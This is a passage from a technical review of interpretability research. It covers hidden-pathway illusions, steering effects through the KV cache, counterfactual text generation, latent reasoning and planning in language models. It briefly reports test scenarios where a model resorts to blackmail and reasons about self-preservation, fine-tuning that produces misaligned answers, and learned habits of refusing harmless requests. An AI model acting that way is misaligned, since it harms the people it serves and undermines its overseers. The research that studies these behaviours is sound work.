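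The detector scored between 0.82 and 1.00 for unit-visible pathways in every model, partly because of how the test was designed. A silent planted unit has a normal range of exactly zero, so clamping it to that range switches it off. The researchers used almost the same method to decide which successes were wrong.

In-range pathways are a harder test because no single neuron leaves its range. Scores on them fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 for the three larger models, while GPT-2 scored 0.94 on verb agreement but only 0.54 on gender. Liu and Chen then moved each layer's activations towards combinations that occur in similar ordinary runs before clamping them. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for verb agreement in Qwen, but the gender task remained near chance in Qwen (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57).

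The detector can also miss pathways that run through attention or other positions, because it clamps only feed-forward neurons at the final position. Later layers may compensate for the clamped neurons (the self-repair problem), which distorts the estimate.

### What alignment search does when a shortcut exists

Liu and Chen also trained distributed alignment search on models with unit-visible pathways, using a loss that depends only on the model's output. They counted a success as pathway-dominated if the planted units supplied more than half of the preference for the new answer. On the gender task, 81% to 100% of the successes were pathway-dominated, depending on the model and the kind of pathway.

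In GPT-2, the search succeeded on 87% to 91% of gender examples with these pathways present, and at least 90% of those successes were pathway-dominated. An intervention can therefore reach high accuracy through the wrong mechanism, at least when a strong enough shortcut exists.

The results for verb agreement varied more. The planted pathways dominated at most 7% of successes in GPT-2, about half in Pythia-6.9B and 47% to 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen attribute the low GPT-2 figure to the strength of the natural signal. The search led to in-range pathways less often, with shares of 6% to 25% on the gender task.

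They also ran a restricted search that could not use the 32 directions in which the latents vary most, or the direction an ordinary search had found in the unmodified model. If those directions contained the whole signal, this search should fail. It still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples in the gender task, and planted pathways dominated 76% to 100% of these successes.

Grant and colleagues penalise the altered latent, whereas Liu and Chen tried penalising unusual activity in GPT-2's later layers. In the unrestricted search on the gender task, this penalty cut the share of pathway-dominated successes from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate dropped only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so the search could find the model's own mechanism once the shortcut was penalised. The penalty didn't fix the problem in the restricted search, where at least 92% of the remaining gender successes were still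 pathway-dominated.

### What happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the detector to the same four models without planted pathways. On every task, including the one with Mary and John, at most 0.8% of the successes from standard methods in GPT-2 and the Pythia models had a hidden-pathway contribution above 1.

Even the restricted search showed no sign of an illusion in these models. When it had to avoid only the ordinary search direction and the direction of greatest variation, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples in Pythia-6.9B, depending on the task. None of these 2,232 successes had a contribution above 1. This is probably because the real signal extends over many directions, so the restricted search could still find part of it. These results fit Wu and colleagues' view better than the idea that success outside the main subspace indicates an illusion.

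Only Qwen2.5-7B gave suspicious results. On verb agreement, 49 of 154 successes had a contribution above 1 when the same restricted search had to avoid one direction of greatest variation, and 47 of 155 did when it had to avoid four. On gender, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All these cases came from interventions at the final token and involved normally active neurons that had left their usual range. The ordinary search produced only 2 such cases among its 808 successes at that token.

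These directions may work through a wrong mechanism, but this is unconfirmed. Nobody can switch off a natural hidden pathway without knowing where it is, and clamping may overestimate the contribution if later layers respond to the clamping. A researcher should investigate any of these directions before using it as evidence.

The low rates elsewhere suggest only that the pathways this method can detect are rare. In the models with planted pathways, a contribution above 1 identified 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was one of the unit-visible kinds, but at most 2.6% when it was the in-range kind. Natural pathways that work through unusual combinations of neurons could therefore be common without appearing in these results.

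Researchers can use planted pathways to test whether a detector works and whether a search will exploit an available shortcut, but not to estimate how often training creates such shortcuts. Liu and Chen chose how strongly the units affect the answer, and they designed some of them to push towards the answer that the intervention was likely to produce. The figure of 81% to 100% therefore describes models with these shortcuts and is not an estimate for published studies. Results for individual configurations are also unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66.

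### What a causal claim should disclose

No detector covers every hidden pathway, so a claim about the model's own mechanism has to rest partly on assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers should state these assumptions. They distinguish validation, which measures what changed when someone intervened, from identification, which requires a reason why that change supports the proposed mechanism rather than another. For example, an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.9 is a validation result, and it identifies the mechanism only if, among other things, the swaps did not work through a hidden pathway.

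Lin and Liu checked whether ten interpretability papers gave such reasons. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Seven had no test that could have counted against their assumptions, and the other three had only a partial one. Five used a validation score to support a causal claim without separating validation from identification, and three did so in part. The two that clearly separated them were both critiques of existing methods, one of them by Makelov and colleagues.

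Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts can't show how common the problem is. They also report that none of 30 papers in a larger audit had a dedicated section. But the coders in that audit saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so this is weak evidence about the full papers. Those coders agreed on only 57% of papers when judging how fully the assumptions were disclosed. The distinction between validation and identification doesn't depend on any of these counts.

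Lin and Liu want researchers to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, what kind of evidence identifies the cause. In the main text, researchers should list the assumptions, give a test or a possible counterexample for each, and explain what would follow if it failed. For patching, the list should include the choice of corrupted prompts, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that this choice can change which components seem to matter.

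A suitable claim about the residual stream direction in GPT-2 would be that the name movers use it to tell which name is repeated. One assumption behind this claim is that the swap doesn't activate a pathway that is inactive on ordinary prompts. Makelov and colleagues' test supports this assumption, because the direction kept most of its effect without the part that the name movers ignore. Clamping the later neurons would be another test. If the assumption were false, the direction could still be used to control the model's answer, but its success would no longer be evidence of how GPT-2 normally chooses the name.

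## How a change spreads through sampled text and hidden reasoning steps

Changing one latent can affect the next token, as in GPT-2's choice between "Mary" and "John", but it can also affect much later words, at positions where nobody intervenes. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) added a fixed direction to layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Vitenko built the direction to replace doubt (as in "Wait, let me double-check that") with a continuation of the solution, and added it only at paragraph breaks. On 1,319 school maths problems, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points.

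The tokens between the paragraph breaks were not steered directly, so the change must have reached them through one or both of two routes. First, later positions read the keys and values (stored in the key-value cache) that the layers above layer 20 computed from the altered latent. Second, the altered latent changes the probabilities for the next word. If the model then writes "Therefore" instead of "Wait", every later position processes a different text, as it would if an unsteered model made the same switch.

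In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered models over a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, sometimes at that token alone. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the models' general abilities. It even influenced the format of final answers that came after long reasoning. Zhu and Zhu also proved that, under certain conditions, adding a vector to one existing token's latent can give an attention head exactly the output it would have had if the prompt had contained an extra word. The vector changes the token's key, which affects how much attention the token gets, and its value, which is what the token contributes. The proof covers one layer and holds the other latents fixed, so it shows what the cache can do in principle. Zhu and Zhu name both routes, but their behavioural results don't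 show how much each one contributes.

### Telling the two routes apart

To separate the routes, a researcher has to vary the text and the intervention independently. Suppose someone steers a model during the first paragraph of its answer and then stops. The outcome is the logit of "Therefore" minus the logit of "Wait" at the start of the third paragraph. The researcher saves one answer written with steering and one written without it, then makes the model process each of them twice, forcing it to take the saved words instead of sampling new ones:

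| Text the model processes | Steering off | Steering on |
|---|---|---|
| Answer written without steering | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Answer written with steering | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Keeping the unsteered text and applying the steering isolates the stored keys and values:

cache effect = 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6

Keeping the steered text and removing the steering isolates the words. The model has to recompute all its keys and values from the text, so that nothing remains in the cache from the steered run:

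text effect = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0

The total effect is 3.0, and 0.4 of it appears only when both changes are present. The same kind of interaction makes noising and denoising give different results. On the steered text, the cache effect would be 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.0 instead of 0.6, so a researcher should report which text was held fixed. The steering must also stop before the position where the researcher measures the outcome. Otherwise the measured cache effect includes the steering's direct effect on the latents at that position.

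The same design works when the change comes from the prompt. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) added a hint that pointed to one answer to a question, then measured the hint's direct effect on the model's final choice and its effect through the model's written reasoning. The reasoning carried a significant part of the effect even when it never mentioned the hint. Some of the hint's direct effects on the combined probability of the other answers were indistinguishable from zero.

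Other experiments show that the cache can carry the effect of an injected concept to a later answer. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into a model's latents early in a conversation, stopped injecting it, and then asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. With an ordinary prompt, the injection barely affected the answer. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, the model detected 39.9% of injections, with false alarms in 0.8% of cases. The researchers attribute the effect to the cache because the injection had ended before they asked the question.

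Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped caches between three open models and versions of them given extra training (fine-tuned) on 12 narrow tasks. When the base model generated answers using the fine-tuned model's cached keys and values, habits such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests generally transferred. One version of Qwen2.5, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 7.2% of the time. The base model never did so on its own, but it did 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout. Skills such as extracting records from text mostly didn't transfer. When the fine-tuned models used the base model's cache instead, they lost most of their new habits.

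These rates mix the two routes, because a base model that has written one German word is likely to write another. Loos and Eberle therefore also held the answers fixed, replaced the cache one position at a time, and compared the resulting next-word probabilities with those of both models. For several habits, replacing the cache at a few tokens of the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message) moved the probabilities towards the fine-tuned model. Replacing it at the last token of the whole prompt often caused another jump, and continuing into the answer usually changed little more. Much of the effect of these habits on the probabilities therefore comes from a few stored positions before the answer begins. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the models seemed to rely less on their caches, so the pattern may be partly due to the light form of training the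 researchers used.

### One sampled text is not enough

Each row of the table above uses one sampled answer, so another sample could have given different words and a different text effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) keeps a model's reasoning up to a chosen point and samples the rest many times. In test scenarios where a model may resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did, even though they looked like an obvious motive.

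When a sentence is removed and the text is resampled, the model may express the same idea in other words. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that sentences that carry out a calculation are usually replaced by sentences of the same kind, while replacements for planning sentences vary more. The researchers therefore also computed a score that counts only replacements with a different meaning.

Resampling gives averages over many possible texts, but sometimes the question is about one text, such as how a particular answer would have read if the model had been steered. Generating a new answer with steering doesn't settle this, because the random draws used in sampling change along with the steering.

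### Replaying the same chance

Ravfogel and colleagues separate the two by writing the random draw as an explicit input. For every position t and every token w in the vocabulary, they draw an independent number u(t, w) from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The model then writes

the token w with the largest sum ℓ(t, w) + u(t, w)

where ℓ(t, w) is the token's logit given the text so far. This procedure chooses each token with exactly its ordinary probability, but all the chance is now in u. With u fixed, the whole text follows from the prompt and the model. To get a counterfactual text, the researcher applies the intervention, computes the new logits and reuses the old noise.

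For one step with three tokens and an intervention that lowers the first logit from 2 to 1.5, the calculation is:

| Token | Noise | Logit | Sum | New logit | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 2 | **2.1** | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Second | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | **1.8** |
| Third | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The original model generates the first token and the altered model generates the second. The second token then becomes part of the text, so both the intervention and the new token change the logits at the next position. The noise at that position stays the same.

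For an existing text, nobody knows the noise, but the observed words limit what it can have been. If the model wrote the first token, that token must have had the largest sum. Ravfogel and colleagues draw noise values that agree with this:

1. Draw the winning sum from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of all exponentiated logits, which is about 2.41 for logits of 2, 1 and 0.
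2. Draw each other token's sum from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's own logit, allowing only values below the winning sum.
3. Subtract the logits. What remains is the noise.

Many sets of noise values fit the same text, so the method gives a distribution of counterfactual texts. In the example, after the first token's logit fell to 1.5, it would still be chosen in about 82% of cases, while the second token would replace it in 13% and the third in 5%. Drawing a fresh token from the altered model would give the first token only 55% of the time. The counterfactual stays closer to the original because it accounts for the noise that favoured the first token. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this kind of counterfactual always raises the probability of the observed token.

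### Side effects of common interventions

A precise intervention should leave unrelated text unchanged, and replaying the sampling noise can test whether it does. Ravfogel and colleagues took the first five words of 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences, had GPT-2 XL or Llama 3 8B continue them for up to 25 tokens, and generated the counterfactual continuations for several interventions. Two interventions used a method called MEMIT to edit a fact in a model's weights, changing the location of the Louvre from Paris to Rome or that of koalas from Australia to New Zealand. Others steered latents towards honesty or from male towards female biographies. The last replaced Llama 3 with the version trained to follow instructions.

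The weight edits were the most precise, but even they changed about 10–15% of the text, measured by edit distance. Most of the sampled continuations stayed identical, but in one, the koala edit changed a species' range from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and northern Italy. Gender steering changed an assistant professor's field from education to microbiology, and honesty steering changed the family a moth was assigned to.

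Edit distance counts changed characters or words, so it doesn't distinguish a harmless rephrasing from a new false claim. One small change early in the sentence may also produce a large distance, because each noise value belongs to a numbered position. If the counterfactual text gains one word, every later noise value is applied to a sentence that has shifted by one place.

Ravfogel and colleagues also generated counterfactuals for 75 texts that mentioned both Paris and the Louvre. After the Louvre edit, 54.6% placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. The 45.4% is a poor estimate of how often the edit fails. Selecting texts that mentioned Paris tended to make the inferred noise favour "Paris", and three of the 13 prompts already contained the word. When "Rome" appeared, other details often changed too. One counterfactual moved the museum's founding from 1308 to 1108 and made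 its founder a pope.

### What the counterfactual assumes about the noise

What a given text would have been depends on how the random draw turns probabilities into a token, which the probabilities alone do not determine. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) describes a common alternative, in which the program draws one number between 0 and 1 and a fixed rule converts it into a token. One such rule gives each token a stretch of the interval as long as its probability and picks the token whose stretch contains the number.

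In the example above, the intervention changes the three tokens' probabilities from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122. A draw of 0.89 selects the second token before the intervention, when that token's interval ends at 0.910, but selects the third token afterwards, when the interval ends at 0.878. This is odd because the intervention lowered only the first token's logit, and the second token is still 2.7 times as likely as the third. If the vocabulary had listed the second token first, every draw that selected it before the intervention would still have selected it afterwards.

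Gumbel noise avoids this because it has a property called counterfactual stability. The sampled token can switch only to one whose probability has grown by a larger factor than the original token's. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two tokens. If the model sampled "A" when the odds were 0.6 to 0.4, it must also sample "A" when they are 0.7 to 0.3.

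Other mechanisms besides Gumbel noise are also stable, so Ravfogel and colleagues add an assumption from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's theory of choice to narrow the options to one. They assume that each option's score is a fixed value plus independent noise from the same distribution for every option. Under this assumption, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities when there are more than two options. They defend the assumption as simple and well established, but no experiment on the model's probabilities could confirm it.

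Someone who wants to know what a particular program would have written should replay that program's own random numbers, but Gumbel noise is a good choice for getting a close match to a given text, changed only as far as the intervention requires. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes changing the target score in a prompt for student writing and replaying the noise to get a similar text at a different level.

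### When the reasoning steps are vectors

Latent-reasoning models such as Coconut produce no text between reasoning steps, so an altered vector passes in full to the next step. Later steps can also read its effects from the cache. CODI also reasons in vectors, but its training pushes some of its latents to match those of a model that writes out its reasoning.

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Zirui Li and colleagues studied both designs with six hidden steps, using versions built on GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They set one step's vector to zero, let everything after it recompute, and counted how often the final answer changed. The share reached 10–20% or more in several models on maths problems, but mostly stayed below 10% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Some steps affected the answer more than others,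 and in several cases the middle steps had the most effect. Answers changed less often in the stronger models.

A zero vector is an unusual input, so in one CODI model the researchers compared it with five other replacements, including average vectors and added noise. The milder replacements changed fewer answers, but the pattern across steps stayed similar. The count of changed answers includes wrong answers that became right, so it measures how much the answers depend on a step, not how useful the step is.

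Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, reached a more negative conclusion about Coconut. They swapped hidden steps between exam questions in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy was 60.9% before the swap and 61.0% after. When they swapped written reasoning instead, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. They describe the hidden steps as placeholders, but swapping them changed between 8% and 23% of the answers, depending on the model, so the hidden steps had some influence even though they added little to accuracy.

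Differences in tasks and training may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Multiple-choice questions gave low figures in both, and many of them require recall more than a sequence of steps. Zhang and colleagues also trained their models on logic puzzles but tested the swap on exam questions, while Zirui Li and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of task. Training can also make the hidden steps so similar that swapping them would change little. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that both designs become unstable as the number of steps grows, and that their latents can collapse into similar states.

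### Long-range routes between hidden steps

To trace how a change spreads, Zirui Li and colleagues altered step t, stopped the reasoning at a later step s, and had the model score the correct answer from there. They measured the influence of t on s as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered and original probabilities. This divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical. Six steps give 15 such pairs, five of which are adjacent steps. If all pairs had equal influence, the adjacent pairs would account for a third of the total.

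In models that wrote out their reasoning for maths problems, at least 60% of the influence between steps passed between neighbouring ones. Influence was much less local in hidden reasoning. Coconut often had strong links from early steps straight to the last one, while CODI's links varied more between models. The published graphs make these routes look simpler than they are because they show only the strongest arrow out of each step, but the researchers calculated the shares from all 15 pairs of steps.

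Part of the contrast may come from differences between the interventions. For written reasoning, the researchers represented each step by the last-layer latent at its final token. In an ordinary transformer, that latent can affect later steps only through the choice of the next word. In Coconut, the corresponding latent is the entire input to the next step, and every later step can attend to the keys and values computed from it. Changing it is therefore a much larger intervention and can directly affect distant steps.

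### Early bias and late commitment

The researchers also stopped the models early to find out when the right answer first became available. The share of everyday-knowledge questions solved rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps, whereas the share of maths questions solved often kept rising until the sixth. But a question counted as solved from the first step that gave the right answer, even if a later step gave a wrong one. With five options, 74% of questions would count as solved after six independent random guesses (1 − 0.8⁶). Lucky guesses are rare when the answer is a number, so the late gains in maths are more informative.

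An available answer may not be a settled one. For yes/no questions, the researchers sampled each question repeatedly, kept those that sometimes ended in "yes" and sometimes in "no", and calculated a score at every hidden step:

superposition = the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)

Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give a superposition score of 0.05, and an even split gives the maximum of 0.5. When the researchers had the model score the two answers, superposition was low from the first step, so the model's output already strongly favored one answer. When they used a probe on the latents, superposition was much higher and did not clearly drop until the last step. They conclude that the output is biased early, while the latents keep both answers available until late.

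The early bias is the better supported half of this conclusion because the evidence for it comes from the model's own probabilities. A probe gives an even split both when the two answers are present and when it can't read either, so a high score could mean either. This is a real concern here because the sampling settings the researchers list, such as temperature, affect only the choice of words. If nothing else varied, every run on the same question had the same hidden steps, and no probe could have predicted which answer would follow.

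A researcher could test the late commitment more directly by pushing the latent towards the less favoured answer at each step in turn and recording how strong a push it takes to change the outcome. If the model commits late, a small push should be enough at the early steps, and the required strength should rise sharply at the last one.

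## Testing whether a model plans words ahead

Some words in a text depend on words that come after them. For example, "She is an" can't be followed by "doctor", and the second line of a couplet has to lead sensibly to its rhyme. A model could plan, choosing the later word first and writing towards it, or it could improvise, writing whatever seems likely and looking for a word that fits when it gets there. Both strategies can produce the same text, so researchers have to intervene on latents to tell them apart.

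In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if it does both forward and backward planning. Forward planning means that, when the text has n tokens, a latent already causes a particular word or concept to appear at position n + k, where k is greater than 1. Backward planning means that the same latent also causes the model to write words in between that lead to that word or concept.

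In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a latent for Austin may already be active at "Texas", and ablating it may stop the model from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was, so there would be no backward planning.

Using a probe to read a future word from a latent shows neither, because the model may not use the information that the probe can read. A probe could also predict many tokens ahead if a model always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though continuing that sequence takes no plan.

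### The rabbit couplet

The best-known evidence of planning comes from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers expected the model to improvise, but the attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token before the second line. At that token, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later made the model more likely to write "rabbit".

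When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. The words before "habit" changed too, since "like a starving" doesn't lead naturally to it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. These results are therefore evidence of both forward and backward planning.

Another experiment tested which position held the plan. The researchers suppressed the features for both candidate words and injected a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, at one position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the newline. In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about moonlight that ended in "light", injecting "green" made the model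 write "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This line doesn't rhyme with the first, but its earlier words fit the new ending.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Jacopin (2026) also points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the researchers gave no numbers for the strength of their interventions, which makes the experiment hard to repeat on other models.

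### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen began by testing whether five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, plan one word ahead. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. All five models got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but only the largest did as well on the "an" cases. The two smallest always wrote "a".

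The smaller models often identified the later word but still did not choose earlier words to fit it. In a similar task, the prompt was "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and the model had to choose "is" or "are". Models below 14 billion parameters could calculate the number of dogs left but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

In the largest model's graph for the first example, features for "accountant" were active at "is" and fed into features that promote "an". To test such planning features, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero on examples the model had got right and multiplied them by five on examples it had got wrong. Where "an" was correct, removing the features made it less likely and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because the model writes "a" by default. Boosting random features didn't help.

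Boosting also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. When these models wrongly wrote "a", far fewer of their planning features were active than when they succeeded. They seem to have the mechanism but fail to trigger it reliably.

The researchers tested a simpler explanation, in which the direction the "accountant" feature writes happens to resemble the output vector for "an". The feature would then raise the probability of "an" directly, without any step that works out which article the noun needs. To test this, they repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, which blocks every indirect effect. Removing the planning features now did less harm, and boosting them made the right article less likely about as often as more likely. Much of the original effect must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote articles.

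The same kind of intervention also worked for "is" in "there is 1 dog left". The model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that explanation is less plausible for "is".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, studied the choice between "a" and "an" in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For pairs of nouns such as "elephant" and "whale", they averaged the latents at the question mark separately for questions with each answer, then added the difference between the two averages while the model answered a new question. In all 23 models, this changed both the noun and the article before it. They conclude that planning is universal and starts at 1 billion parameters.

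This seems to contradict the finding that the smallest Qwen-3 models always write "a". However, the prompts of Maar and colleagues included two worked examples, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", which may have helped small models. The steering vector, which is the difference between the averages, may also include a direction for the article itself, because questions answered by "elephant" also require "an". Adding the vector could then change "an" to "a" without involving the noun. The steering result alone can't exclude this, so the experiment with frozen features is better evidence of planning, though in fewer models.

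### Where the model keeps the rhyme

A model has to plan further ahead to write a couplet. Most researchers have intervened at either the last word of the first line or the newline after it.

Interventions at the last word of the first line provide little evidence about planning. If a researcher replaces an early-layer latent at "fright" with one for "fear", all later computation uses something close to "fear". The model will then produce a new rhyme even if it looks back for the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line.

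The newline is more informative because its token is the same in every couplet, so the model must have moved any information about the rhyme there. But the model might only be storing the sound there until it needs it. If changing the model's representation at the newline produces a new rhyme, that is evidence of forward planning, but researchers have to examine the words between the newline and the rhyme separately.

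Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared reading models' internal representations with intervening on them. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest model they studied from each of three families (Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B), the probes did much better at the newline than at the first words of the second line. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the models do something in couplets that they don't do in ordinary text.

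They then patched the newline with latents from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word, and counted how often the second line rhymed with that word. In Gemma-3-27B, this happened in 63% of samples at the best layer (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In the other two models, the rate was near zero at every layer, although the rhyme could be read from the newline's latents. Those two models get the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout. In Gemma-3-27B, the effect of patching the last word drops sharply around layer 30, as the effect of patching the newline rises.

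To find out how the rhyme gets to the newline in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui first patched attention heads one at a time, which had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly the newline attended to the last word, and path-patched several of the top heads together. Patching five heads in layers 28 and 30 produced the new rhyme in 57% of samples, or about 90% of the effect of patching the whole latent. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. Adding more of the ranked heads didn't help, and with fifteen the rate fell to 32%.

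The patching results come from only five pairs of prompts. At the best layer, the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs, and the confidence interval for the 90% figure extends above 100%. The prompts in the paper's appendix also include the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the patch could not change how the line began, and the experiment tests only forward planning. A steering experiment with ten groups of rhymes showed the same pattern, with success rates of 85% to 95% at the newline in the middle layers of Gemma-3-27B and almost no effect in the other two models.

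Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect on rhymes only in Gemma-3-27B and the older Gemma 2 9B. Gemma-3-27B still rhymed well when they blocked its attention to either the last word or the newline, but not when they blocked both. So even the model with the clearest effect at the newline can rhyme without attending to it.

### When an injected word reaches only the next position

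Jacopin tried the Claude 3.5 Haiku newline experiment on much smaller open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one test, Jacopin had Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line of a poem and injected a feature for "around" at the newline before it. The model began the line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, but the injection had no visible effect on the rhyme at the end of the line. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", in a poem where the line was supposed to rhyme with "about".

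An automatic count could have missed this, because the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. Some of these lines began with "around" and ended with it again, or with a rhyme for it. Among lines where the injected word had not already appeared before the end, the number fell from 20 to 4.

Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing a graph back from "rabbit". The small models might therefore have had plans that Jacopin's features didn't capture. To check, Jacopin patched the whole newline latent in every layer, using a second poem that differed only in the last word of the third line. Jacopin could run this test only in Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rarely rhymed on the poems the test needed.

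The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with the patch, compared with 4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The newline latents of the two poems did differ, so the model had stored some information about the last word at the newline, but made little or no use of it for the rhyme.

### Do the words in between lead to the rhyme?

The evidence for backward planning in open models is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The largest model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. They then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted features from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, and the words before it often changed too.

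To test whether the changed words suited the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the steered one. They then had the model complete both lines while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often with both lines, so the changed words had not made it measurably more likely.

The graphs suggest that this is because Qwen-3 comes close to improvising the second line. The rhyme has little effect on how the line starts. Near the end, features that signal the end of a line make the model attend back to the first line and copy features for that line's final sound.

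Hanna and Ameisen did find signs of shorter plans. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they steered with such features in simple children's stories, the larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that led to the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But only a small minority of the couplets had these features, and the results were sensitive to the strength of steering.

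Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, leaving, for example, "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the model supply the missing word. If the model had planned the line around a rhyme for "brick", it should produce such a word more often than chance, even without the first line to rhyme with. All the models did. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme also led to that rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to their own.

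Both results can be right. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, and the steering already pushed the model towards the new rhyme, so a small additional effect from the preceding words could easily go unnoticed. Maar and colleagues removed everything else that favoured the rhyme, so even a slight effect would be noticeable.

Their test also doesn't show how early the planning begins, because one well-chosen word just before the end could be enough to pass it. They examined four couplets from Gemma 2 9B in which the steered and unsteered lines first differed two to five words before the end. Patching only two attention heads at those points recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the output only towards the end of the second line. That fits a plan for the last few words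 better than a plan for the whole line.

The poem's topic could also explain part of the result. Lines that rhyme with "night" are often about darkness and light, so the average difference between two groups of lines may reflect topic as well as sound. A line about light is more likely to end in "light" even if the model isn't preparing a rhyme.

### Planning in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use a narrower definition of planning. The model must have a sparse autoencoder feature that promotes a specific later word. Subtracting the feature's direction must change the next token, change at least one token between that token and the later word, and remove the later word from the text. A plan for a sound such as "-ight" might not qualify, because the sound doesn't correspond to a single word.

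By this standard, the instruction-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 improvises the carrot couplet. It generated the line "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met all the conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, when features for sounds and for compulsion ("had to grab") together favoured the word.

The researchers also tested 60 short programming tasks that this model solves. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left 36 undecided. In many of the undecided cases, the later word already appeared in the prompt or the intervention produced nonsense. In one planned case, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python writes as `x[1]`. When the researchers suppressed features for "1" early on, the model closed the bracket without giving a sorting rule.

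Without instruction tuning, the model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for the right token, "2", and for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature led it to the correct formula. This suggests that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans, but 13 tasks provide only weak evidence.

Some of these plans are doubtful. In an example that needs a formula for tetrahedral numbers, Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for "2" back to a first-layer latent at the word "find". The task was probably to "find the n-th tetrahedral number". If so, "tetrahedral" comes after "find", and the causal mask prevents the latent from containing information about which formula the model will need. The latent then can't be a plan for "2", though it may affect the answer.

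### Does planning grow with scale?

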